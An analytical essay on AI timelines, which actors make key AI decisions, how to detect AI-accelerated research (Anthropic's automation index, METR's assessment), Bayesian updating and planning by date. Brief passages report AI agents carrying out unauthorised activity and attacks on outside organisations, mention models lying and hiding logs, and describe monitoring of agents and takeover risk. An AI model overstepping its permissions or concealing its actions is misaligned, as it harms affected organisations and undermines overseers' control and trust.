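| Policymakers in the US and China | They decided on chip exports, the accord and the bilateral talks | Right |
| The EU, as another candidate | The Commission gained powers over general-purpose models and began to use them | Right |
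| The UK, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, as other candidates | They took none of these decisions | Not tested |
| Leading AI firms with very large computing resources | They decided every pause | Right |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as examples | Of the three, only Google signed the accord | One clear hit |
| "Perhaps" a few key semiconductor firms | Nvidia lobbied on exports and signed the accord | Right |
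| TSMC, ASML, Google's chip teams and the startup Graphcore, as examples | The chip decisions centred on Nvidia | Missed the main firm |

Muehlhauser correctly predicted which groups would make the decisions, but he got most of the companies wrong. The groups were easy to predict, because almost anyone would list governments, large technology firms and chip makers, and he excluded very little. The events of 2026 show only who has been deciding so far. Later events may matter much more, and others could make the most important choices.

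For anyone using the list to choose an employer, its most serious mistake was leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic. Muehlhauser knew OpenAI's work well, since *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* lists several OpenAI papers among the research that had informed him most. He may have expected the owners of the largest data centres to make the decisions. Microsoft and Amazon have influence because they supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, but their executives did not decide the pauses. A forecast for 2035 should probably list roles, such as "the head of whichever company trains the best model", and add names later.

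The list also omits state legislatures, which passed binding rules while Congress did not, and organised staff at AI companies. Employees can refuse to do the work or campaign together, as those behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter did. Because no company can yet train a frontier model without skilled people, staff have some power to delay a training run, but that power will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

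Outside evaluators are missing too, and they don't fit easily into the table of decisions. METR and Redwood couldn't order a pause or forbid a restart, but they could find a problem and publish it, which put pressure on the people who had those powers. Journalists had a similar effect on chip policy. So the method needs a fifth question: who can force the decision onto the agenda? Outsiders will often find this easier than getting into the meeting where the decision is made.

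An estimate of who will make the decisions now has to include AI systems. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. People still decided whether OpenAI should pause and whether the Commission should investigate, but the agents' actions forced them to make both decisions at times nobody had chosen. People can affect what agents do only beforehand, through training, access restrictions and monitoring, and not by lobbying them.

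### How the answer changes with the date

The later powerful AI arrives, the less we can infer about who will be in charge from who makes the decisions in 2026. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes guesses by two authors, Mia and Will, for three possible dates for the full automation of AI R&D. Mia guesses how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whereas Will guesses how likely the United States is to win the race to AGI and, separately, how likely any country is to gain such an advantage.

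| Full automation by the end of | Mia: US gains the advantage | Mia: China gains it | Will: US wins the race | Will: any country gains the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Will and Mia seem to give the United States similar chances of gaining a decisive advantage. If the chance of a decisive advantage is the same whichever country wins the race, multiplying Will's two figures gives the United States about an 86%, 60% and 30% chance of gaining one, compared with Mia's 85%, 55% and 35%. Will looks much more confident in the United States because he estimates its chance of winning the race, which a country could do without gaining a decisive advantage.

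Both authors are guessing at these numbers, which they use for a back-of-the-envelope calculation in a rough research note, and agreement between two colleagues is weak evidence. But they give reasons for the trend. American companies have the best models today, and the United States controls the chip supply chain. With more time, China could learn to make advanced chips at home. A later intelligence explosion is also more likely to depend on producing chips in bulk, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. Other companies or a government project could also displace the current American leaders.

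A person who is unsure of the date has to combine the guesses. Suppose she gives 2027 a weight of 15%, 2035 a weight of 35%, and 2045 the remaining 50%. These weights are only an illustration. With Mia's figures, the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage is then

$$0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.35 \times 0.55 + 0.50 \times 0.35 \approx 0.50$$

The same calculation for China gives 37%, which leaves about 13% for cases where neither country gains such an advantage. Someone with these beliefs would be unwise to ignore Chinese policymakers, even though no Chinese official can stop a training run at OpenAI today.

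The date also affects how few people might end up in control. Mia guesses that if the United States dominates, the risk of a coup there is about 22% in the 2027 case and 7% in the 2045 case. If China dominates, she puts the chance that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources at about 50% in every case. Weighted by the chance she gives each country of dominating, the risk from an American coup falls from about 19% in 2027 to about 2% in 2045, while the risk from Chinese dominance rises from about 5% to about 25%. Her guesses imply that people who expect AI soon should worry more about checks on power inside the United States.

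### Would governments take over?

Government control of AI projects would change almost every answer about who makes the decisions at the companies. A president's appointee might decide when to train or pause a model, and staff might need security clearances to know that the decision existed. Forethought expects government control to be more likely if timelines are longer.

There are good reasons to expect governments to intervene eventually. Governments care about military power, and a technology that could give one country a decisive advantage would be hard to leave to private companies. More years would also bring more incidents, which would increase public demand for action. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to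 have the power to halt the deployment of AI models that could cause a catastrophe. The president has already shown, by lobbying Nvidia's board, that he can influence a company without a new law.

Events in 2026 are also the best argument against expecting a government takeover soon. After AI agents had attacked outside organisations, the administration asked companies to police themselves. Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The people who know how to build frontier models work for the companies, and a government that took over might lose many of them. If AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, there may be no time to set up a government project, and Forethought expects one of today's leading companies to reach full automation first.

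Governments can also exert control without running a project, by licensing chips, requiring audits or reserving the right to block a release while company staff continue to build the models. A law of the kind Amodei has proposed would give officials a veto over the most important choices without nationalising anything. Such partial control seems more likely than a takeover in the next few years, at least if Congress acts.

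A full government takeover would most reduce the influence of people who rely on contacts at AI companies. Forethought says that the AI safety community has close ties to the leading companies and would probably find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, even with years to build political connections.

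## Telling whether the period has begun

When Hadshar wrote about crunch time in January 2023, she had seen no work on which concrete signs would show that important decisions were starting to cluster. People have since proposed many signs and measured several, but nearly all are signs of something narrower, that AI is speeding up AI research. That is close to what Cotra means by crunch time, but it is only indirect evidence of whether important decisions are clustering. Research could speed up for a year before anyone faced an important decision, or governments could make the main decisions while research was still slow.

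Even the narrower question may not get a clear answer in time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It considers existing evidence insufficient and wants companies and researchers to collect better indicators.

### Signs that Cotra would watch

Of the evidence Cotra told 80,000 Hours she would want, benchmark scores are the easiest to collect and the least informative, because models soon reach the top of each test and researchers have to write a harder one. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. Cotra said in 2025 that even perfect scores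 on all the benchmarks of the time wouldn't convince her that an AI could take over the world. Like Naam, she thinks benchmarks overstate how well AI does ordinary work.

She would still like companies to publish their best internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could use a much stronger unreleased model in its own research without outsiders knowing. A guarantee that internal models are never far ahead of public ones would also solve this problem.

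Controlled trials can show whether AI makes people work faster. METR ran an early trial with software developers and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, but she was glad someone had checked benchmark scores against real work. Companies could run similar trials by giving a new internal tool to some teams before others. But a trial takes time, and the tool may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Finishing tasks sooner also doesn't guarantee faster progress, since staff may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

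Cotra is especially interested in the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Human review can limit the pace even when AI writes most of the code, which is the figure company leaders like to announce. Suppose a change takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If AI writes it instantly and a person still reviews it, the work goes at most ten times as fast. The share that AI also reviews therefore helps show how much faster research could go and how far people trust the AI. It could mislead if staff were rushed into handing over review before the AI was ready.

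The clearest sign would be researchers inside a company discovering things faster than before. Cotra calls this a "very late" signal, and thinks a company that sees it should certainly sound the alarm. She also wants companies to report their worst safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs.

### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic has published more of this evidence than Cotra had in 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports figures from the company's stock-market filing. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor guide to progress, since nobody claims that Anthropic's research is going 45 times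 as fast.

In September, Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
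- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. This is a weak check because the two models may make the same mistakes, including overrating Claude's contribution. Having people grade a random sample of the tasks would show how large that problem is.

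The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised a quarter of the work to AL4. Anthropic's work could then have changed much less than the index did.

Anthropic's monitoring figures give a rough idea of how much the company leaves to AI. Mint reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. Anthropic also disclosed that 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July went to safety work. This is a first measurement of the division of effort that worries Cotra, although Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

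According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI model that could advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is a goal, so it gives little idea of how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI now.

The best evidence so far is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because outsiders examined the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not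 be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The assessment shows why Cotra wants companies to report internal scores. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump in the spring followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration is much harder to dismiss when the internal models are included.

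It is less clear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it, but its estimate of AI's share is a guess. Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity don't settle the question either. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more precise answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

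Progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People could have invented that method without help from AI, and scores would have risen just as much.

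Outsiders can also look for signs that companies can't easily hide. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms raise the value of each chip faster than factories can supply new ones. He thought in spring that prices might be rising. But they would also rise if more customers wanted to use chatbots, so this sign is hard to interpret on its own.

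### What the evidence supports

Cotra's crunch time, in which ten years of progress happen in one or two, has probably not begun. It would require progress at least five times as fast as before. METR estimates a speedup of about two times, and even three would fall well short. METR also understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest that this could change soon.

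The process that leads to Cotra's crunch time seems to be under way, at least at Anthropic. After reading the assessment, Cotra, who now works at METR, said the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. But evidence about Anthropic doesn't show what is happening elsewhere, and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data suggests slower progress on real work.

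Under Muehlhauser's definition, the measurements are some evidence that important decisions are close, but they can't show whether this year's choices matter more than those of 2030. Judging that requires looking at the decisions themselves, including the political ones of 2026, and asking which would be hard to undo.

This alarm would also come too late for some people. If the legislator with the three-year law waits for proof that AI R&D is fully automated, she will miss most of her own crunch time, so an uncertain forecast is more useful to her than that proof. The head of an AI company can wait for much stronger evidence.

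### How far one sign should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a new sign should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that crunch time has begun, and then learns of a sign that is three times as likely if it has begun as if it hasn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) She converts her 20% to odds, multiplies by three, and converts back:

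$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 3 = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.75}{1 + 0.75} \approx 43\%$$

The sign more than doubles her probability but leaves it below 50%. A second sign of the same strength, independent of the first, would triple the odds again and raise her probability to 69%.

Now suppose both signs come from the same company's data. The company may have exaggerated the first sign, or its tests may favour its own models, and either fault would probably affect the second sign too. So once she has seen the first sign, she should expect the second even if crunch time has not begun. Say the second sign then has a 90% chance of appearing if crunch time has begun and a 75% chance if it hasn't. Seeing the second sign multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 and raises her probability from 43% to about 47%.

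Much of the evidence from 2026 overlaps in this way. The automation index, the share of code that Claude writes and the staff's estimates all come from Anthropic. METR's judgement is independent, but it too relies on Anthropic's data. A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would therefore add more than another figure from Anthropic would, even if it was less detailed.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Anthropic found no work at AL5. Suppose there would be a 30% chance of finding none if crunch time in Cotra's sense had begun, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. This would lower the person's probability from 43% to about 19%, slightly below where she started. Someone who updates only on dramatic news will end up too confident that the period has begun.

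### Sounding the alarm too early or too late

Whether a 43% chance is enough to act on depends on which mistake would be worse.

| Who | If they act too early | If they act too late |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She gives up training that would have made her more useful | She is still training when others make the decisions |
| A funder | It spends on projects it understands less well than it would later | It still has money, but too little time to turn it into useful work |
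| A government | It imposes costly rules and makes voters distrust later warnings | It regulates after companies have done what it wanted to prevent |

Let $E$ be the cost of acting too early and $L$ the cost of acting too late. If $p$ is the probability that the period has begun, acting is better when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)E$, which means when

$$p > \frac{E}{E + L}$$

Suppose a government's emergency plan would do 1 unit of harm if it proved unnecessary, while having no plan in a real emergency would do 9. The government should prepare the plan once $p$ exceeds 10%. If halting all large training runs too early would do 3 units of harm and halting them too late would do 2, it should halt them only once $p$ exceeds 60%. At 43%, it should have the plan ready but let training continue. People who think a late response could mean human extinction would give $L$ a far larger value, and so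 would halt training at a much lower probability.

Governments and funders can usually act in stages like this. An individual has fewer options, since she can't quit a degree gradually, but she can often take a short leave or return to her old field after a false alarm. A funder can't recover money it has spent, though the organisations it funded may still be useful if the alarm was false.

Acting in stages also helps if the uncertainty never clears. Hadshar contrasted a world where someone's probability that crunch time is happening jumps from 5% to 65% with one where it stays at 48% indefinitely. In the second world, someone who waited to be sure would do nothing, when she could have taken every step whose threshold is below 48%. She could decide in advance which steps those are.

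The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed that governments make such decisions ahead of time. They would specify which kinds of automated AI R&D could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as helping people use existing AI. Settling the response beforehand would save time in an emergency, but it would also give companies a reason to report figures just below the threshold.

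### Secrecy and public reporting

The difference between "less than two" and "about two" has already caused a dispute. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

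A company's incentives can lead it to overstate or understate its progress in public. Cotra points out that if a company seems to be progressing very fast, competitors will try to copy it, and if it seems slow, investors may lose interest. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". This statement is consistent with the August report but has a very different emphasis. Readers should therefore consider whom a company was addressing before they treat its figures as a sign that the period has begun.

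A company with a long lead could hide much more, since it would only need to sell products that are slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra thinks staff would quite likely leak what was happening, but she doubts that rumours at San Francisco parties could persuade officials in Washington, London or Brussels to take action that requires sacrifices.

Wiblin suggested that companies could report confidentially to a government agency. Australia's Productivity Commission, where he had worked, could demand almost any document from any company, although he never saw it use that power. Cotra thinks this would be better than nothing but prefers public reporting, for three reasons. Government bodies are often short of technical staff, and a team of 10 or even 50 people might not interpret the evidence quickly enough. Researchers are also still working out which indicators matter, and a public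 debate would help them. Finally, a whole society has to believe the alarm, as happened with COVID. She thinks it would be powerful if a prominent sceptic such as Narayanan could examine the data and change his mind in public.

Public reporting has drawbacks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions of METR's assessment by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, a report meant to warn people about an intelligence explosion could help start one. Companies would also be embarrassed to publish their worst safety incidents, so they might investigate less to have less to disclose. Cotra considered having a third party publish anonymous industry-wide averages, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess which figures belonged to which.

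These objections apply much more to training methods than to results. A rival learns little it can use from a benchmark score or an overall estimate of how much faster progress has become, both of which Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but it could learn a great deal from a description of the training methods behind them. A reporting law could therefore require companies to publish scores and estimates every quarter, and to give the technical explanation only to outside evaluators with full access. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement about causes, which METR said its readers already have to do more than it considers ideal.

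## Weighing effort between early and late dates

After estimating how likely each date is, a person still has to choose which dates to plan for. The most likely date may be the wrong choice, because a person's *leverage* (how much they can change the outcome on a given timeline) may be several times greater if AI arrives earlier or later.

Suppose an engineer and a student both see a 20% chance that AI companies fully automate AI R&D within three years and an 80% chance that it takes longer. A year of the engineer's work would do 5 units of good in the early case and 1 unit in the late case. Weighting by probability gives 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the early case and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late one, so she should plan for the early case even though she thinks the late one is more likely. The student could do 1 unit of good in the early case and 2 in the late case, which gives 0.2 and 1.6. The student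 should therefore plan for the late case, even though the two agree on the probabilities.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because leverage is usually higher there. This is because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work on it brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the total work on a risk lowers it by the same amount. The value of one extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the total. If the world does 5,000 person-years of work before an early arrival and 50,000 before a late one, the extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case. But all else is rarely equal, and most of the later debate is about what else changes with the date.

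### The DIAL method

*Timelines to what?*, which came out in June 2026, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Its author posts under the name tlevin and works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving. The method produces a DIAL distribution, short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". It starts by dividing the future into periods and giving each period $i$ a share $w_i$ of the total importance of decisions about AI. Multiplying each share by the leverage $L_i$ in that period and rescaling the results to 100% gives the DIAL share $D_i$:

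$$D_i = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

The importance shares come from Greenblatt, who endorsed "something like" them in a conversation with tlevin. They are weighted later than his forecast for the automation of AI R&D because he expects many important choices to follow that automation. For leverage, tlevin uses 2029 to 2036 as the baseline, counting earlier effort three times as much and later effort a third as much.

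| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The adjustment nearly reverses the order of the periods, moving the years after 2036 from the largest share to the smallest and the period before 2029 from the smallest to the largest.

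So much depends on the multipliers, and the support for them is weak. tlevin crudely adapted them from the median answers to a 2024 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked its own staff a slightly different question. *Timelines to what?* doesn't give the question's wording or the number of respondents, and warns that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". Its author thinks the arguments for more extreme multipliers are about as good as those for milder ones. That is a reason to keep tlevin's multipliers as a central guess, but also to try others. The other multipliers in this table are illustrations.

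| Leverage before 2029, in 2029–2036, and after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (no adjustment) | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (tlevin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 1/2, 1, 2 (late dates favoured) | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

The eight years from 2029 to 2036 account for about a third to a half of the total weight in every row. The multipliers mostly move weight between the next two years and the years after 2036, so people planning for the early 2030s have less reason to worry about getting the multipliers right.

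The periods also differ in length. At the end of 2026, only two years remain before 2029. If all of Greenblatt's 15 points fall in those two years, they average 7.5 points a year, compared with 6.25 a year over the following four years. Even without adjusting for leverage, a year of work now would be slightly more valuable than a year in 2030.

A subtler problem is that Greenblatt's importance shares cover the decisions people make in each period, whereas the multiplier of 3 is for worlds in which AI arrives before 2029. Some decisions in 2027 and 2028 will matter mainly if AI arrives later, and much of the case for extra leverage doesn't apply to them. If such decisions account for 5 of the period's 15 points, the product is 10 × 3 + 5 = 35 instead of 45, and the average multiplier falls from 3 to about 2.3.

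### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?* gives the example of a person who could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each year after she finishes it until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV matters more. Without the degree, her impact would be the same every year.

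If someone deciding whether to get a degree plans around a single date for transformative AI, such as a median of the end of 2033, the two options are equally good. She would work for seven years without the degree or five with it, and each of those five years would count 1.4 times as much (5 × 1.4 = 7). When tlevin instead spreads the probability of AI's arrival over several periods, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

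Greenblatt's importance shares make the degree look better. By studying in 2027 and 2028, she misses decisions worth 15 points. In return she gains 40% on the 45 points that fall between 2029 and 2036:

$$0.4 \times (25 + 20) = 18$$

The degree therefore gains her 18 points and loses her 15. But if her work counts three times as much before 2029, she loses 15 × 3 = 45 points by missing those two years, far more than the 18 she gains.

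The verdict changes long before the multiplier reaches 3. The cost of the degree is $15L$, where $L$ is her leverage before 2029 compared with the years after, and the gain is still 18. The degree therefore loses whenever

$$L > \frac{18}{15} = 1.2$$

Someone who thinks the true multiplier is 2 or 5 should reach the same decision as tlevin, because the decision depends on whether working early has any clear advantage, not on the exact size of that advantage.

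The result is more sensitive to the 15 points. *Timelines to what?* notes that some of the key decisions have probably already happened, and she can't influence those either way. If they account for 5 of the 15 points, she gives up only 10 by studying, and the break-even multiplier rises to 1.8. At a multiplier of 3, the degree is the better choice only if fewer than 6 points are left for 2027 and 2028.

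Recent evidence points the other way. Greenblatt estimated these shares before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. If that evidence moved just 4 points of importance from the years after 2036 into 2027 and 2028, those two years would total 19 points. Pursuing the degree would then be the worse choice even if working early had no special advantage.

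The length of the course matters too. At a multiplier of 3, a two-year degree would have to double her yearly impact to be worth taking, because she would lose 45 points and the improvement would apply only to the remaining 45. With a one-year degree, she would lose 7.5 × 3 = 22.5 points and would already benefit from it in 2028. If it made her 40% more effective, she would gain 0.4 × (22.5 + 45) = 27 points, so it would be worth taking. A shorter course probably teaches less, but this one would break even at an improvement of one third.

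The example's author has made a similar choice, taking four years' leave from a master's degree, and probably doesn't plan to return. But *Timelines to what?* doesn't advise everyone against such degrees. A master's is fairly flexible, because someone who graduates in 2028 will be well placed for the following years if little has been decided by then. Research aimed specifically at a late arrival is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

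### Why early dates might offer more leverage

Greenblatt argues for working on early dates mainly because they are more neglected and have clearer targets. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person's work matters more. If it takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably work on the problem, and the work already under way will have more time to succeed.

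Targets are clearer for early dates because people can already name the companies and countries most likely to build powerful AI in the next two years, the techniques they would use and the politicians who would be in charge. A safety researcher can test an idea on today's models and expect the result to apply to systems built in that period. Someone preparing for 2045 can't know which of today's techniques companies will still use.

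Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later, more than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI comes early. A monitoring system that an AI company builds for 2028 could still protect it in 2035, but a programme that trains teenagers for AI policy careers would produce nobody in time for 2028. Plans are also easier to postpone than to bring forward. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who prepares for 2028 and sees it pass quietly can make a new plan. He makes an exception for work that takes years and can't be rushed at the end, such as building a community.

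Delaney describes a further reason to focus on early dates, for people who think that the overall risk of disaster is low. Most of that risk may come from unusually early arrivals. Suppose the chance that AI arrives before 2029 is 20%, between 2029 and 2036 it is 30%, and later it is 50%. Suppose also that the risk of a takeover is 40%, 10% and 2% in those three cases. Multiplying each pair gives 8%, 3% and 1%, so two-thirds of the total risk of 12% comes from the least likely of the three periods. (These numbers are invented.)

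But a high risk is not always easy to reduce. People who think disaster is very likely may prefer to work on the cases where success is still within reach, and these may be the late ones. Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, which makes the disagreement precise. If $p$ is the chance of avoiding disaster, a small amount of extra effort raises it in proportion to

$$p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 50% and small when success or failure is nearly certain. Suppose an optimist gives humanity a 60% chance if AI comes early and a 95% chance if it comes late. The formula gives 0.24 for the early case and about 0.05 for the late one, so her effort does five times as much in the early case. A pessimist who puts the chances at 2% and 30% gets 0.02 and 0.21, so his effort does ten times as much in the late case. The two could therefore agree on when AI will come and still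 disagree about which case to work on.

Politics may also make early work less productive. Delaney notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules should put more weight on later dates. The policy student would miss the last two years of that administration. If she wants to work in the federal government, her leverage in those years could well be below the break-even figure of 1.2, even if the average person's is 3. This concern wouldn't apply to a job with a state legislature that is already passing AI laws.

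Delaney lists arguments on each side and finds the case for early dates somewhat stronger. He suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. In the equally weighted combination of Kokotajlo's, Ord's and the expert panel's forecasts, that date is about 2032, seven years before the median. He admits that this approach is very simplistic and that people should in theory weigh the effects of their work under every possible date.

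### Forethought's reply

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, questioned the already familiar arguments for early leverage. They accept that early arrivals are more neglected and probably more dangerous, but think these points leave out much of what changes with the date.

Resources grow over time. Taylor and MacAskill report that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be about 2 to 6 times as large after eight years. By then, researchers would also know more about which problems matter and how to solve them.

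Growth helps less if everyone else's effort grows too. If each doubling of the world's total effort lowers the risk by the same amount, a group's influence depends on its share of that total. A community that grows sixfold while the total grows tenfold ends up with 40% less influence than it started with. Forethought similarly argues that if AI comes late, governments and other philanthropists will have had time to take up the best opportunities, and they may deal with the risk of an AI takeover without help from today's community.

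Forethought's more original point is that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards. It separates two ways of improving the long-run future:

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta p \times V \qquad\qquad \text{trajectory impact} = p \times \Delta V$$

Here $p$ is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, $V$ is the value of the future if people avoid one, and $\Delta$ is the change someone's work makes. A safety researcher who makes a takeover less likely raises $p$, and her work is worth more if the future she helps save is good. A lawyer who makes coups harder raises $V$, but his work is wasted if AI takes over anyway.

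Taylor and MacAskill each estimated $V$ for the three dates by which AI R&D might be fully automated. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that any one of several kinds of failure would prevent this. Each estimate is the chance of avoiding all of these failures, and each row of the table is conditional on success in the rows above it.

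| Chance of avoiding | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
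| People settling on bad values, or failing to bargain with each other | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Published value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's figure for 2027, for example, is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Her figure for 2035 is 0.27, which makes the later future 29% more valuable. MacAskill's figures make it 54% more valuable. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who works on preventing a takeover should therefore plan for 2027 only if she could lower the risk at least 1.3 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 by Taylor's figures, or 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's.

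MacAskill and Taylor agree much more on the ratio than on the values behind it. MacAskill thinks the future is about a fifth as valuable as Taylor does, mainly because he doubts that the people in power will have good enough values. Their disagreement hardly affects the choice between 2027 and 2035, but it matters a great deal for the choice of problem. If, even without a takeover, humanity would reach only about 5% of what it could achieve, there is far more room to improve the outcome than if it would reach 20% or 30%.

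Forethought gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason early dates have lower value, but the row for it accounts for only a small part of the difference. Moving from 2027 to 2035 improves the chance in that row by a factor of 1.05 in Taylor's estimates and 1.08 in MacAskill's. The chance of good enough values improves by factors of 1.14 and 1.22, and the chance of avoiding bad values or failed bargains by 1.10 and 1.21. Concentrated power also affects the row on values, because a group of 100 rulers is less likely than a whole society to include people with good values. But Taylor calls her numbers in that row "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of his in the row on bad values and bargaining.

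The figure for 2045 also contains an error, since Taylor's four chances multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. With the corrected figure, the future is about 75% more valuable for 2035 than for 2045, not 93% as Forethought reports. The order of the dates stays the same.

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own exercise. They first thought later dates would probably lead to better futures, because early ones seemed so chaotic. They then gave more weight to the possibility that China would lead in AI by 2045, which lowered their estimates for that date. They say they could have assigned the highest value to the earliest date if they had used a slightly different model, or the same model on another day. They consider the numbers less important than their main point, which is that $V$ needs to be considered at all.

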